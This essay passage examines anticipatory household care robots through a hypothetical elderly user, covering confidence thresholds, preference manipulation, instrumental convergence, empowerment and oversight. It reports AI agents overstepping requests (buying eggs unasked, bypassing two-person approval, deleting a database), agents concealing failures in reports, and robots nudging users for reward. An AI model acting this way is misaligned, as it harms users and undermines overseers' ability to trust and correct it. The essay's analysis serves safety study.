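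Her values may also change. Suppose Ruth once agreed in writing that the robot may help her wash, but she now has dementia and pushes its arm away. The robot should stop and fetch someone, because her distress is real even if she no longer remembers the agreement. The opposite case is harder. If she once wrote that no machine should ever wash her, but now smiles when the robot brings a warm flannel, it isn't clear whether her earlier decision still binds anyone. Substituted judgment supports following her written refusal, while Tronto's emphasis on response is a reason to give more weight to her smile.

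A robot can also meet every practical need and still leave someone neglected. Laitinen and colleagues cite research suggesting that the more confused older people are, the less others touch them, although touch may be the best way left for people with severe dementia to communicate. If the robot anticipates thirst so well that the nurse stops looking in, the patient gets enough water but less company. Laitinen and colleagues admit that the alternative may be no better, since in many care homes today a busy nurse leaves the tray and hurries out.

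### "The Machine Stops"

Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, uses fiction to look for the limits of machine care. His main example is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small rooms and a Machine supplies food, sleep and medicine. When Vashti, the main character, mentions during a video call that she feels unwell, an apparatus drops from the ceiling, takes her temperature and gives her medicine while she lies powerless.

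The Machine here is reactive, because Vashti is already ill. What makes the scene frightening is that she can't stop it.

Christian is more interested in what the Machine does to people over a lifetime. It destroys strong infants because they would be unhappy in a world with no trees to climb, and he concludes that care has to accept people as they are. Care must also enable people to look after one another and, where possible, to stop needing care. Vashti's son Kuno complains that the Machine keeps developing, but not towards human goals. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), a boy whose house does everything for him is horrified at the thought of tying his own shoes. Fiction isn't evidence that automated care has such effects, but these stories describe a harm that wouldn't show up in a count of the needs met.

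Acceptance can't mean giving people whatever they try to get. Christian discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goal from their behaviour and adopts it as its own. By default, such a system would help a compulsive gambler gamble. Christian suggests that a carer might refuse because she has preferences of her own, because the person's future self may be grateful, because he may have higher goals that conflict with gambling, or because she may have an objective view of what is good for him.

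These grounds differ greatly when applied to Ruth's second sherry. If the robot refuses it because her daughter disapproves, it is obeying her daughter. If it follows an objective standard of health, her doctor would be making the decision. The other two grounds appeal to Ruth's own point of view, but the robot still has to guess what she will think tomorrow or which of her goals is higher, and it could ask her. Christian's clearest examples are about parents and children, but Mill thought that the burden of proof shifts when the person is an adult of sound mind, so the robot would need a much better reason to refuse Ruth a drink than to keep a child away from an electrical socket.

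### Which objections are about anticipation?

One way to find out is to replace the glass at eleven with the glass at two, which Ruth hasn't asked for either.

Most of the objections apply equally to reactive and anticipatory robots. If a robot stands over Ruth until she drinks, it is paternalistic no matter when it brought the glass. If someone else controls its settings without any check, bringing the glass three hours earlier or later doesn't make her freer. Both kinds of robot also raise the question of who decides what she needs. These are objections to help that Ruth can't refuse or to power that she can't control.

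Two objections get stronger when the robot acts early. The first is that the robot has weaker evidence. At eleven it has only a forecast of her need, and there is plenty of time to discuss it with her. That is a good reason to tell her or ask her, and a very good reason not to force anything on her, but it doesn't count against putting a glass within her reach.

The second objection applies even when the help is welcome and easy to refuse. If the tea arrives before Ruth has thought of it, she can accept it or send it back, but she has lost the chance to decide on it herself. Mill thought that a person's way of arranging his life is best partly "because it is his own mode", which gives Ruth a reason to care who starts things as well as how they turn out. The objection has little force against the glass at eleven, since she would otherwise have forgotten to drink, and it doesn't count against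 filling the kettle and leaving the rest to her. It matters more if the robot also plans her supper, her walk and her bedtime, because she could then spend most of the day responding to its suggestions.

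## How does more aggressive anticipation enlarge what a robot does?

A robot that at first only brings Ruth water can end up planning her supper and bedtime without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen when its designers only lower the confidence threshold, lengthen the lead time or add a kind of need. Each change widens the robot's range of action, meaning the things it may do on her behalf, including preparation, purchases, observation and contact with other people.

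### Lowering the threshold

Suppose Ruth has 44 possible needs on an ordinary day. Four, such as her morning coffee, each have a probability of 0.8. Ten, such as a cardigan after lunch, each have a probability of 0.4. The other 30, such as a new bulb for the hall light or an extra cup for a neighbour who drops in, each have a probability of 0.1. The table compares three confidence thresholds, assuming each action fully meets the need if it arises.

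| Threshold | Actions | Needs met | Needless actions | Extra needless actions per extra need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 10.2 | 33.8 | 9 |

At the lowest threshold, the robot meets every need, but more than three quarters of its actions are unnecessary. In a 16-hour waking day, it does something for Ruth about every 22 minutes, compared with every four hours at the highest threshold. By the expected-value rule, the last 30 actions are worthwhile only if meeting a need does at least nine times as much good as an unnecessary action does harm, and putting out an extra cup hardly meets that condition.

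A lower threshold also adds new kinds of job, because unlikely needs are more varied than likely ones, which tend to be few and repetitive. The robot has to make coffee and lay a table to act on the four likeliest forecasts, but it may also have to climb a stepladder, answer the door and search a drawer for batteries to act on all 44. It could have done these extra jobs before, but no forecast that called for them reached the higher threshold.

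The robot's probability estimates are also least reliable for the unlikely needs. In 60 days of records, a need with a daily probability of 0.1 arises about six times and one with a probability of 0.05 about three times, so the robot can easily confuse them. If the true probability for each of the last 30 needs is 0.05 rather than 0.1, the robot takes 19 needless actions for each of those needs it meets, instead of nine.

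### Acting earlier

Suppose the robot predicts that Ruth's daughter will come to lunch on Sunday and that Ruth will cook trout. An hour ahead, it can lay the table. A day ahead, it can buy the fish with Ruth's money. Several days ahead, it can book a delivery and ask her daughter whether she is coming. The robot is still helping with one lunch, but by acting earlier it also spends money and contacts other people.

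These preparations have larger consequences than laying a table, and the robot has to make them on weaker evidence. It may be 95% sure about the trout on Sunday morning, when the fishmonger is shut, but only 60% sure on Thursday, when it could still order the fish. A robot that shops in advance will therefore probably need a lower threshold too. If the trout costs £12, ordering it on Thursday wastes an average of £4.80 of Ruth's money.

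Early preparation can also give the robot a reason to make its forecast come true. If it loses points for wasted food, then after buying the trout it scores better if Ruth eats it. When she mentions on Saturday that she fancies an omelette, reminding her about the fish improves its score. A considerate person might remind her too, but the robot bought the fish without asking, so it narrowed her options before she knew there was a choice to make.

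### Covering more kinds of need

A robot that handles drinks needs access to the kitchen. To handle medicines, it also needs Ruth's prescriptions and a way to contact the pharmacy. To pay her bills, it needs access to her bank account.

The robot needs other people to provide company for Ruth. If it predicts that she will be lonely on Wednesday and messages her daughter, the daughter may drive for an hour and find that her mother isn't lonely. The daughter suffers most from this wrong forecast, and the robot may know nothing about her preferences.

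Different kinds of need also conflict. Heating the flat is good for Ruth's health but uses money she could spend elsewhere, and a visitor is good company but may tire her. Five kinds of need form 10 pairs that could conflict, and ten kinds form 45. A robot that only brings drinks never has to settle these conflicts, but one that covers most of her life has to decide how much of her pension should go on heating, even if its designers only meant to add another useful service.

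### Watching more closely

The designer can avoid many needless actions by improving the forecasts instead of lowering the threshold. Suppose better observation lets the robot sort the 30 unlikely needs into 3 with a probability of 0.8 and 27 with a probability of about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.6, it now acts seven times a day, meeting 5.6 needs with 1.4 needless actions, compared with 3.2 needs and 0.8 needless actions before.

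To do this, the robot has to find signs of all 30 needs, and these signs appear in different places. A neighbour's visit may show up in Ruth's messages, and an infection may show up in how often she goes to the bathroom at night. The robot has to watch for every sign all the time, although only about three of these needs arise on a given day. For needs that come once a year, such as being left alone on the anniversary of her husband's death, it may need records from several years.

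A robot with a high confidence threshold can therefore still be intrusive. It might rarely bother Ruth but record almost everything she does, along with whatever her visitors say and do. The simple expected-value rule includes the harm of a needless action but not the privacy Ruth loses to the observation behind the forecast, which she loses even on days when the robot does nothing.

### Making Ruth easier to predict

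A robot can also improve its forecasts by changing what Ruth does. Setting out the coffee things already makes her a little more likely to have coffee, but a robot rewarded for correct forecasts can get more reward by pushing her further toward what it predicted.

Suppose Ruth has coffee on 60% of mornings, so a robot that always predicts coffee is right 60% of the time. If it moves the tea to a high shelf and she then has coffee on 90% of mornings, it is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the robot earns one point for each correct prediction and loses one point when Ruth complains about the shelf on the first day. On average, a robot that moves the tea will be 0.7 points behind one that doesn't after one day, but 2 points ahead after ten days. A robot that maximises each day's score separately will therefore leave the tea where it is, while one that maximises its score over several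 weeks has a reason to move it.

Rewarding the robot for satisfying Ruth's preferences doesn't remove the problem. A robot that heats ready meals perfectly but ruins half its leek pies will satisfy her more often once she prefers ready meals.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's preferences are part of the state of the world, so an AI system's actions can change them, and the designer has to decide which preferences count. If the robot serves whatever Ruth prefers at each moment, it benefits from making her easy to please. If it serves the preferences she had when it arrived, it will keep making leek pie after she has gone off it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

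This result about formal models shows that the incentive exists under certain objectives, but not that any household robot has learned to act on it. In an earlier study of recommender systems (2022), Carroll and colleagues found that a system trained with a penalty for unwanted preference shifts could avoid manipulating simulated users and still hold their interest.

### Losing options by small nudges

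*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues more broadly that an AI system which aims only to do what people intend will tend to reduce their agency, meaning roughly the worthwhile goals they will be able to choose and achieve in the future. Working out how an action affects someone's choices far in the future takes a lot of computation, so it may be easier for a powerful system to make people's wants simpler. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they are not.

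Mitelut and colleagues simulate a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that bring the same reward on average, while random influences slowly change how much the person values each one. Over 10,000 steps, the person continues to choose all four. They then add an AI adviser that recommends the option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation changes that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. By the end, the person almost always chooses the same option. Mitelut and colleagues offer no experimental evidence that AI systems seek out predictable people.

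The random influences push in different directions and largely cancel out, while the adviser keeps pushing towards the current favourite, which leads it to recommend that option again. An adviser that knew only the person's initial values still reduced the choices, but less severely. A hard limit on how far the adviser could change any value preserved the choices better.

The result depends on a feedback loop that Mitelut and colleagues built into the model. They left out influences such as boredom, which would probably lead Ruth to ask for something else after two weeks of leek soup. Still, the simulation shows how a person could lose options even if the system doesn't aim to remove them. It also suggests a danger in frequent help. Ruth's robot would take nearly seven years to make 10,000 small nudges at four actions a day, but less than eight months at 44 a day.

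### Do long-term goals favour gathering resources?

A robot may also have a reason to widen its range of action, because money, information and authority help with almost any task. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their existing goals and amass resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. His argument for self-preservation applies to agents with goals about the future, which they can help achieve if they still exist then.

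Direct access to Ruth's bank account might be a useful resource for her robot. Suppose the robot takes 30 minutes to persuade her and complete the forms, and then saves two minutes on every errand. It recovers that time after 15 errands, and over a year of daily errands it saves about 12 hours. The robot can therefore have good reason to seek access if it will do her shopping for a year, but not if it will only deliver one pint of milk.

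Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove theorems about when an agent will take resources. Their agent acts in several separate regions and chooses the plan with the highest total value at the end. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in one region, but some plan there replaces all the resources it uses and produces a surplus. If that surplus lets the agent achieve more elsewhere, every optimal plan involves taking resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

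They illustrate this with a universe made of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit for a unit of energy, then spend the energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It values 1s in every region except one. If the other regions start with enough 0s, its best plan is to burn all the digits, or all but one, in the region it doesn't value. A robot that counts the needs it meets but places no value on Ruth's savings similarly has no reason of its own to leave them alone.

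Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that always finds the best plan, which practically requires it to know everything. They acknowledge that the model may reveal little about what a limited algorithm would do. They suggest avoiding powerful agents that maximise a goal, or choosing a goal that gives the agent the right reasons to care about what it affects.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. He therefore rejects the inference, often made in arguments for instrumental convergence, that an agent will seek a resource because it would be valuable to have.

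He then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of decisions, he finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and keep more choices for later.

Suppose there are ten prizes, one offered each day, and the agent can take today's prize or wait. It should take the first only if it prefers that prize to all the others. With random desires, the chance of this is one in ten, so it waits 90% of the time. This tendency to keep choices open can also favour risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, it favours Russian roulette over a safe option, because the safe option ends the game while the roulette leads to further choices if the agent survives.

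Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources or technology, and concludes that the thesis is mostly false. His conclusion is compatible with the theorems, which apply only when the benefits of taking the resource make up for the losses. It offers limited reassurance about a care robot, because nobody would choose the robot's goals at random. If designers reward the robot for meeting as many of Ruth's needs as possible over several years, access to her bank account would help it achieve the goal they gave it.

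Narrow, urgent tasks are much safer because they give a robot less reason to accumulate resources. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. GAP, the planner from Patel and Chernova, moves household objects no more than two hours ahead, so it has little to accumulate. Having a robot meet more kinds of need weakens this protection, because one resource can then serve many purposes. A longer lead time weakens it only if the robot's goals also become longer-term. The robot could order trout three days early and still have no goal beyond Sunday lunch.

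### Keeping a person's options open

Instead of guessing what Ruth wants, a robot could try to increase what she is able to do. Researchers measure this with empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. When every action has a predictable result, the formula is simple:

empowerment = log₂(number of outcomes the person can reach)

Suppose Ruth can reach only two places because boxes block the hall, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the robot moves the boxes and she can then reach eight places, her empowerment rises to 3 bits. The robot doesn't need to predict where she will go.

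According to Mitelut and colleagues, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) trained "altruistic" agents to increase the number of states another agent could reach, even when that agent's goal was unclear. In three simulated environments, the altruistic agents did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues (2020) tested a related method with people remotely operating a simulated craft. The method could help when goal inference failed because the list of goals was ambiguous or wrong. But exact empowerment was too hard to compute in real time, so they used an approximation.

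Empowerment counts options regardless of their value. Leeks, potatoes and eggs can become several suppers, but once the robot has made them into soup, Ruth can only have soup. A robot that only maximises her options might therefore leave the ingredients raw. It might also leave the gas on for someone with dementia, since a lit stove makes more things possible. Even harmless options take effort to consider, and Gallow points out that it can be rational to prefer a shorter, curated list.

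Helping one person can also restrict another. In a flat that two people share, the robot might move an armchair out of one person's way and into the path of the other's wheelchair. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) found that, in simulated environments with several people, an assistant that increased one person's empowerment could reduce another's influence and rewards. Having the assistant consider everyone's empowerment reduced the problem, but the person it was originally helping then did worse.

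Mitelut and colleagues propose instead valuing each goal by how much it contributes to the person's well-being and whether she can achieve it. If an action reduces a goal's value, they multiply what remains by a penalty factor, so that gains elsewhere don't automatically make up for the loss. Suppose eating well is worth 5 to Ruth and cooking is worth 4, for a total of 9. The robot takes over most of the cooking, which raises eating well to 10 and lowers cooking to 1. The total would rise to 11 without a penalty, but a factor of −2 changes the value of cooking from 1 to −2 and brings the total down to 8, so the robot should leave the cooking to her.

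But if the robot takes over all the cooking, the factor has nothing left to multiply, so the total is 10, which is better than the total for leaving Ruth alone. As written, the formula can penalise a partial loss more than a complete one. Basing the penalty on the size of the drop would fix this.

### The case for a wider range

A robot with a narrow range of action can fail people too. One that only handles drinks may do nothing about smoke coming under the neighbour's door. The essay *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems should sometimes act to benefit people other than the user without waiting for instructions. One of its examples is a delivery driver who notices that an elderly resident hasn't collected their post for days and knocks to check on them.

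Forethought expects the benefits to grow as AI systems get more responsibility, because many small acts of this kind could add up. It also warns that companies could use "prosocial" behaviour to spread their own values. It suggests that companies limit such behaviour to uncontroversial cases and publish what they have trained their systems to do. For instance, Ruth's robot might warn a neighbour about smoke, but it shouldn't try to influence her vote.

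Another objection is that an AI system that cares about good outcomes might seek power to achieve them. Forethought would therefore train virtues and simple rules instead of broad goals, have them apply only in relevant situations, and rank them below honesty, obeying the law and accepting human control. It also recommends less training on long-term results for these behaviours. It admits that these limits would lose some of the benefits, and that unrequested good deeds could make it harder to recognise a system acting against its developers. If a system sabotages someone's research, for example, people may not know whether it is trying to escape control or prevent harm.

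These benefits are a prediction, and Forethought is mainly concerned with systems much more capable than a household robot. But its example of the driver shows that a robot can cover more kinds of need without becoming more aggressive in other ways. Like a reactive robot, the driver waits for evidence that something may be wrong. His response is also mild, since a needless knock does little harm. Several of the essay's other examples also involve pointing out a problem or suggesting an option. They make a stronger case for letting a robot mention many kinds of need than for letting it act on all of them.

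### Software agents that did more than people asked

Some software agents can already take a wide range of actions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 kinds of failure, several of which could occur in the same incident. They also distinguished low autonomy, where a person is involved in each of the agent's contributions, from high autonomy, where the agent leads the work.

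The largest category, with 261 incidents, is boundary violations, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31, which it could do because it had access to his stored card. He had asked only for information, although the agent may have been broadly right about his next goal, since people often look for eggs in order to buy them.

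Another 44 incidents involve permissions that extend beyond their original purpose. A lawsuit alleged that Siri, which had permission to listen for "Hey Siri", also captured other conversations. Apple settled for $95 million without admitting liability. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve certain changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

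The boundary violations included 170 at low autonomy and 91 at high autonomy. The databases contain only incidents that became public, and Wang and colleagues warn that their counts don't show how common each failure is. The difference therefore doesn't mean that agents with less autonomy are more likely to overstep. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels, but at high autonomy an error more often became an action before anyone could review it.

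Most of these agents went beyond a request, whereas an anticipatory robot may act without one. A closer parallel is a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks under a standing assignment, which let it buy things without a request for each purchase. Customers persuaded it to give away stock and set prices to zero, and it bought items including a live fish before the business went broke.

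ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, also acts without a new request, but its actions are much more limited. It researches topics overnight, using past conversations and, if the user connects them, email and calendar. The next morning it might suggest a meeting agenda or remind the user to buy a birthday present. It can have access to a lot of information about the user, but a wrong forecast mostly produces a suggestion the user can ignore.

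### From software to a physical robot

The problems with purchases and permissions also apply to Ruth's robot, because it would order trout through the same kind of software. If she gives it her card details for groceries, it can misuse them as Operator did. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the underlying model. The same should be true of a robot.

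A robot's physical work is much slower than a software agent's actions, though. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. If each of Ruth's 44 possible needs takes the robot ten minutes, it will be busy for over seven hours a day, and she will have time to notice many of its mistakes. This slowness limits how far a designer can lower the threshold for fetching and carrying, but not for orders and messages, which the robot could send in seconds.

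Physical mistakes can also be harder to reverse. Some companies can restore a deleted file from a backup, but Ruth can't undo a broken hip or a swallowed tablet. The incidents Wang and colleagues describe mainly involve software, so they provide little evidence about this kind of harm.

Even switching off a robot can be more dangerous than switching off a smart speaker. When a German man's Alexa speaker started playing loud music at two in the morning while he was away, his neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. If someone cuts the power to Ruth's robot while it is carrying a pan of hot soup, it may drop the pan.

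## Who can check an action that nobody asked for?

Before anyone switches off Ruth's robot, someone has to notice that it is doing something wrong. If she asks for tea and it brings soup, she can tell it made a mistake. If it heats soup at eleven because it expects her to be too tired to cook at noon, she has no request to check the action against. And if it messages her daughter that Ruth seems tired, Ruth may never find out about the message.

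Oversight means being able to know what a robot does and why, judge its actions, and stop or reverse them. In the off-switch game, the robot can propose an action and wait, so the person only has to judge it. A robot at home takes many actions without proposing them first, and the people who could check them may be busy or frail, or may have interests of their own.

### Permission in advance

A standing permission can take the place of a request. Ruth agrees in advance to a class of actions, and she can withdraw her agreement at any time. Its scope has to be precise enough for somebody else to tell whether a given action falls within it. "Look after me" fails this test, but Ruth could agree to something like this:

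- The robot may bring water, tea or juice from the kitchen.
- It may do so to prevent a shortage of fluid that it expects the same day.
- It may bring up to four drinks a day, all before four in the afternoon.
- It may use its log of her drinks for this, but not her messages.
- The permission ends on 30 September, or when she says so.

If the robot brings a glass at six in the evening, it has broken the rule, even if Ruth happens to be thirsty.

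Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, builds a theory of proactive assistants around permissions like this, which he calls mandates. He thinks current AI agents mostly know how to carry out a task once something has triggered it, and that the harder question is whether to act at all, and if so, when and how. He calls this the activation problem. In his example, an assistant notices three things at once: an urgent warning from its user's workplace, a string of texts from relatives about something at school, and signs that the user has been sitting still for hours. An assistant that interrupts the user three times has failed, even though it perceived everything correctly. It should raise the work warning first, unless the texts are about a child on the way to hospital.

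Ferreira's solution puts a gate between being ready to act and acting. The assistant estimates how much a situation matters to the person at that moment, which determines how ready it is to respond. It then weighs the situation against its commitments, its authority, its uncertainty and the available responses, which include asking, waiting and deliberately doing nothing. Suppose Ruth's robot is 95% sure that she will be lonely on Wednesday. If she hasn't allowed it to contact people, it must not message her daughter, however confident it is, but it could still ask Ruth whether she would like to phone her daughter.

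This separation is useful because, under the expected-value rule alone, a strong enough forecast would justify acting. But Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, presents a theory without experiments, so nobody knows yet how reliably a robot could apply it.

A permission also can't show whether an action was sensible, since Ruth's rules would allow four unwanted glasses of water a day. Ferreira points out that software has to translate a mandate into goals and priorities, and may do so inexactly. For example, "prevent a shortage of fluid" might become "count the glasses", so that the robot ignores the fluid in her soup. And Ruth can't give permission for needs that nobody has thought of. When the robot forecasts a new kind of need, it can ask once about all needs of that kind, instead of asking every time.

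### A record of the forecast

To judge a glass of water that was within the rules, someone needs to know what the robot expected. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Brought water at 11:00 |
| Forecast | 75% chance that she drinks nothing before 14:00 |
| Evidence | Warm day, no visitors, last drink at 8:30 |
| Permission | Daytime drinks |
| If the forecast is wrong | One glass to wash |

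Ruth can now point out that a neighbour came round at ten and made tea. The robot has to save its forecast before it acts, so that nobody can change the number to fit the result. Over a summer, a reviewer can also check whether forecasts of 75% come true about three times in four, provided the robot randomly withholds some glasses.

Records have limits, though. Ferreira compares the user's position to the robot's. Ruth can only infer what went on inside the robot from its logs and explanations, just as the robot can only infer from outward signs that she is tired. A log may show that the robot retrieved a memory and sent a message, but not why that seemed appropriate.

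The explanations may also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which software agents misstated the reasons for their actions or wrote reports that concealed failures. The paper suggests checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions. For Ruth's robot, that means separate software should record its movements, orders and messages in a log the robot can't edit.

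A complete record would also be, in effect, a diary of Ruth's life, so it would be better to keep the detailed entries for a few weeks and then only the totals.

### Why not approve everything?

Ruth could insist on approving each action. If the robot asks before acting on each of her 44 possible needs, and each question takes 20 seconds, she will spend about 15 minutes a day on approvals. She could probably spare the time, but by the thirtieth question she may be saying yes without listening.

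Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Their paper, which reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment, argues that overseeing an AI agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

1. People who approve routine actions over and over start to do it by habit. They also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, particularly if they see it before forming a view of their own.
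2. Because the system does the work, people get less practice at it and become worse at spotting mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.
3. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the system may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

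In Ruth's flat, the robot might learn that "Shall I do the usual?" gets a yes more often than a question that mentions a £12 trout. Its questions could then become less informative without anyone intending it.

Decades of research on automation support the first two steps, although much of the recent evidence concerns people who use software agents at work. Experienced programmers, for instance, treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues present the third step as a possibility. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people only have to judge the results a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while it works through a plan of many steps.

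That difference is smaller for physical help. Ruth can see at a glance that a mug is on the table, which is much easier than reviewing a long piece of code. She can't see an order or a message, so those need closer checks.

Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list are for workplaces, with breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Ruth can't hand over to a colleague at three o'clock. Others would suit a home:

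- The person says what she wants before hearing the suggestion. If the robot asks Ruth what she fancies for Sunday lunch and only then mentions trout, she is less likely to agree out of habit.
- The robot collects related actions and presents them together, so that Ruth reviews Sunday lunch once instead of approving the fish, the potatoes and the delivery separately.
- The reviewer's own behaviour serves as a warning sign. Suppose Ruth's daughter used to spend five minutes on a weekly list of the robot's actions and reject two of them, and now spends 30 seconds and rejects none. Either the robot has improved or she has stopped reading.
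- A planted mistake can distinguish these explanations. If the list includes a delivery of cat litter that never happened and the daughter approves it, she isn't reading the list.

Planted mistakes are reasonable for a daughter who has agreed to them, but they would be a bad idea for someone with dementia, who may already struggle to tell what really happened.

### Sorting actions by what a mistake would do

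The robot doesn't need to ask about every action. Whether it should ask depends mostly on how easily somebody could reverse a mistake and how much harm the mistake would do in the meantime.

| If the action turns out to be wrong | Example | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth can reverse it in seconds | Setting out a mug | Acts, and records it |
| Reversing it takes some effort or money | Starting the washing machine | Tells her first, and stops if she objects |
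| Nobody can fully reverse it, or it affects someone else | Throwing away letters, messaging her daughter | Waits for her to say yes |

Suppose 34 of the 44 daily actions belong in the top row, 7 in the middle and 3 at the bottom. The robot then asks Ruth 3 questions a day instead of 44.

Someone still has to check the other actions now and then. The top row produces 238 entries a week. If one in 20 is a mistake and her daughter reads ten at random each week, she has a 40% chance of seeing at least one mistake in a week and an 87% chance over four weeks. That is enough to discover that the robot keeps putting out the wrong mug. A sample this small will miss most individual mistakes, which is acceptable only because they are minor.

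The sorting depends on the person as well as the action. If the robot moves a chair by a foot, the daughter can easily move it back, but if Ruth's eyesight is poor, Ruth may fall over it first. Small actions can also add up to a change she can't easily reverse. For example, if the robot always fills the kettle, she may lose the strength to lift it.

Waiting for consent can cause irreversible harm. If Ruth is unconscious, the robot should call an ambulance without waiting for her consent. She can authorize this beforehand with a standing permission that defines what counts as an emergency.

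Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, propose rating AI agents from 0 to 2 on criteria such as staying within scope and asking for confirmation, then converting the total for each group of criteria to a score out of 10. They haven't tested the method yet. One group, on preserving people's control, has four criteria, including asking for confirmation. A robot that would throw away Ruth's letters without asking could still get full marks on the other three, which would give it 6 out of 8, or a respectable 7.5 out of 10.

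### Delays, undo and spending limits

A robot that acts several days ahead can finish a job before Ruth knows there is anything to object to. The simplest remedy is for the robot to tell her what it plans to do and wait before doing it. For example, it tells her at nine on Thursday morning that it will order trout at six that evening, so she has the day to cancel.

The delay helps only if she notices. Let q be the probability that she sees the notice in time and cancels an order she doesn't want. With g and c as before, the threshold for ordering falls from c/(c + g) to

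(1 − q)c / ((1 − q)c + g)

Suppose an unwanted trout costs Ruth £12 and having one in time is worth £6 to her. Without a delay, the robot should order when it is at least 67% sure she will want the trout. If a delay lets her catch 80% of unwanted orders, the threshold falls to 29%. But if the designer lowers it that far, Ruth will get many more notices and read fewer of them. If she then catches only 30% of unwanted orders, the threshold should be 58%, and a robot still using 29% will waste her money. The delay protects her best if the designer keeps the threshold at 67%.

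Undo works well for objects, especially if the robot does the undoing. If it has rearranged the cupboard, it should put everything back itself rather than leave Ruth to reach for the top shelf. Information is much harder to take back, and even the robot's own memory may be difficult to clear. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report by the team that develops Kicker, a personal health assistant, describes a test in which the team deleted an entry about a trip from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After 11 idle minutes, an entry about the trip was back, because the software could still read the original messages. The test didn't cover the system's more thorough way to forget a subject. If Ruth tells her robot to forget that she fell, it may likewise relearn this from its video.

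Spending limits are more dependable, especially if they cap total spending rather than the size of each order. A robot limited to £20 per order could still place five orders a day, whereas a limit of £30 a week keeps its spending to at most £1,560 a year, however wrong its forecasts are.

The bank should enforce the limit, not the robot. In another Kicker test, an assistant with permission only to read email tried to save a draft. The assistant's own software failed to check the permission, but the simulated email service refused the request. Ruth's bank can protect her in the same way when the robot's software doesn't.

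### How Alexa's Hunches went from asking to acting

Amazon has already moved a mass-market voice assistant, Alexa, from suggesting help to giving it unasked. Amazon (2018) announced a feature called Hunches, which would learn how people usually left their lights, locks and plugs, and detect when something was different. If someone said good night with the living room light on, Alexa would mention the light and ask, "Do you want me to turn it off?"

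Two years later, Amazon let customers choose to have Alexa act without asking first. In *Coming Soon*, Grossman (2020) told device makers that customers would be able to let Alexa turn off lights, start a robot vacuum cleaner, or adjust a thermostat or water heater when it had a hunch that they were out or asleep. He presented this as giving people fewer things to think about. The feature was available by December (Grossman, 2020, *Now Available*).

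Amazon kept several of the safeguards described above. According to Tom's Guide's *Alexa now acts on 'Hunches' to adjust your smart home*, suggestions were on by default, but customers had to opt in before Alexa would act on them, and they could choose which devices it controlled. The actions were also easy to reverse. Some thermostats already had automatic schedules, so Grossman described a way for the thermostat and Alexa to coordinate which one was in control and show the customer. Otherwise, someone in a cold room wouldn't know which system to correct.

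The permission is fairly broad, though. According to Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*, completing the setup turns on automatic actions, and customers can then switch off categories such as lights or plugs. Alexa also automatically groups devices unless the customer turns this off.

In 2022, Amazon reported that Alexa initiated more than 30% of smart home interactions without anyone saying anything. The figure includes Routines, which people can set up themselves to run at a certain time or when something happens, so it doesn't measure how many interactions came from forecasts. It still shows how common it has become for a home to do things that nobody has just asked for.

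Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, predicted that Alexa will learn people's grocery orders and ultimately "just order ahead of time for you" (Fortune, 2025). Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon introduced in May 2026, is a partial step toward this. Customers can schedule it to add pet food or detergent to their cart, which they then review before paying. With Auto-Buy, it buys an item when the price falls to a level they have set. With Buy for Me, it completes a purchase from another shop using their stored address and card. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes these as tools that can act on a customer's behalf.

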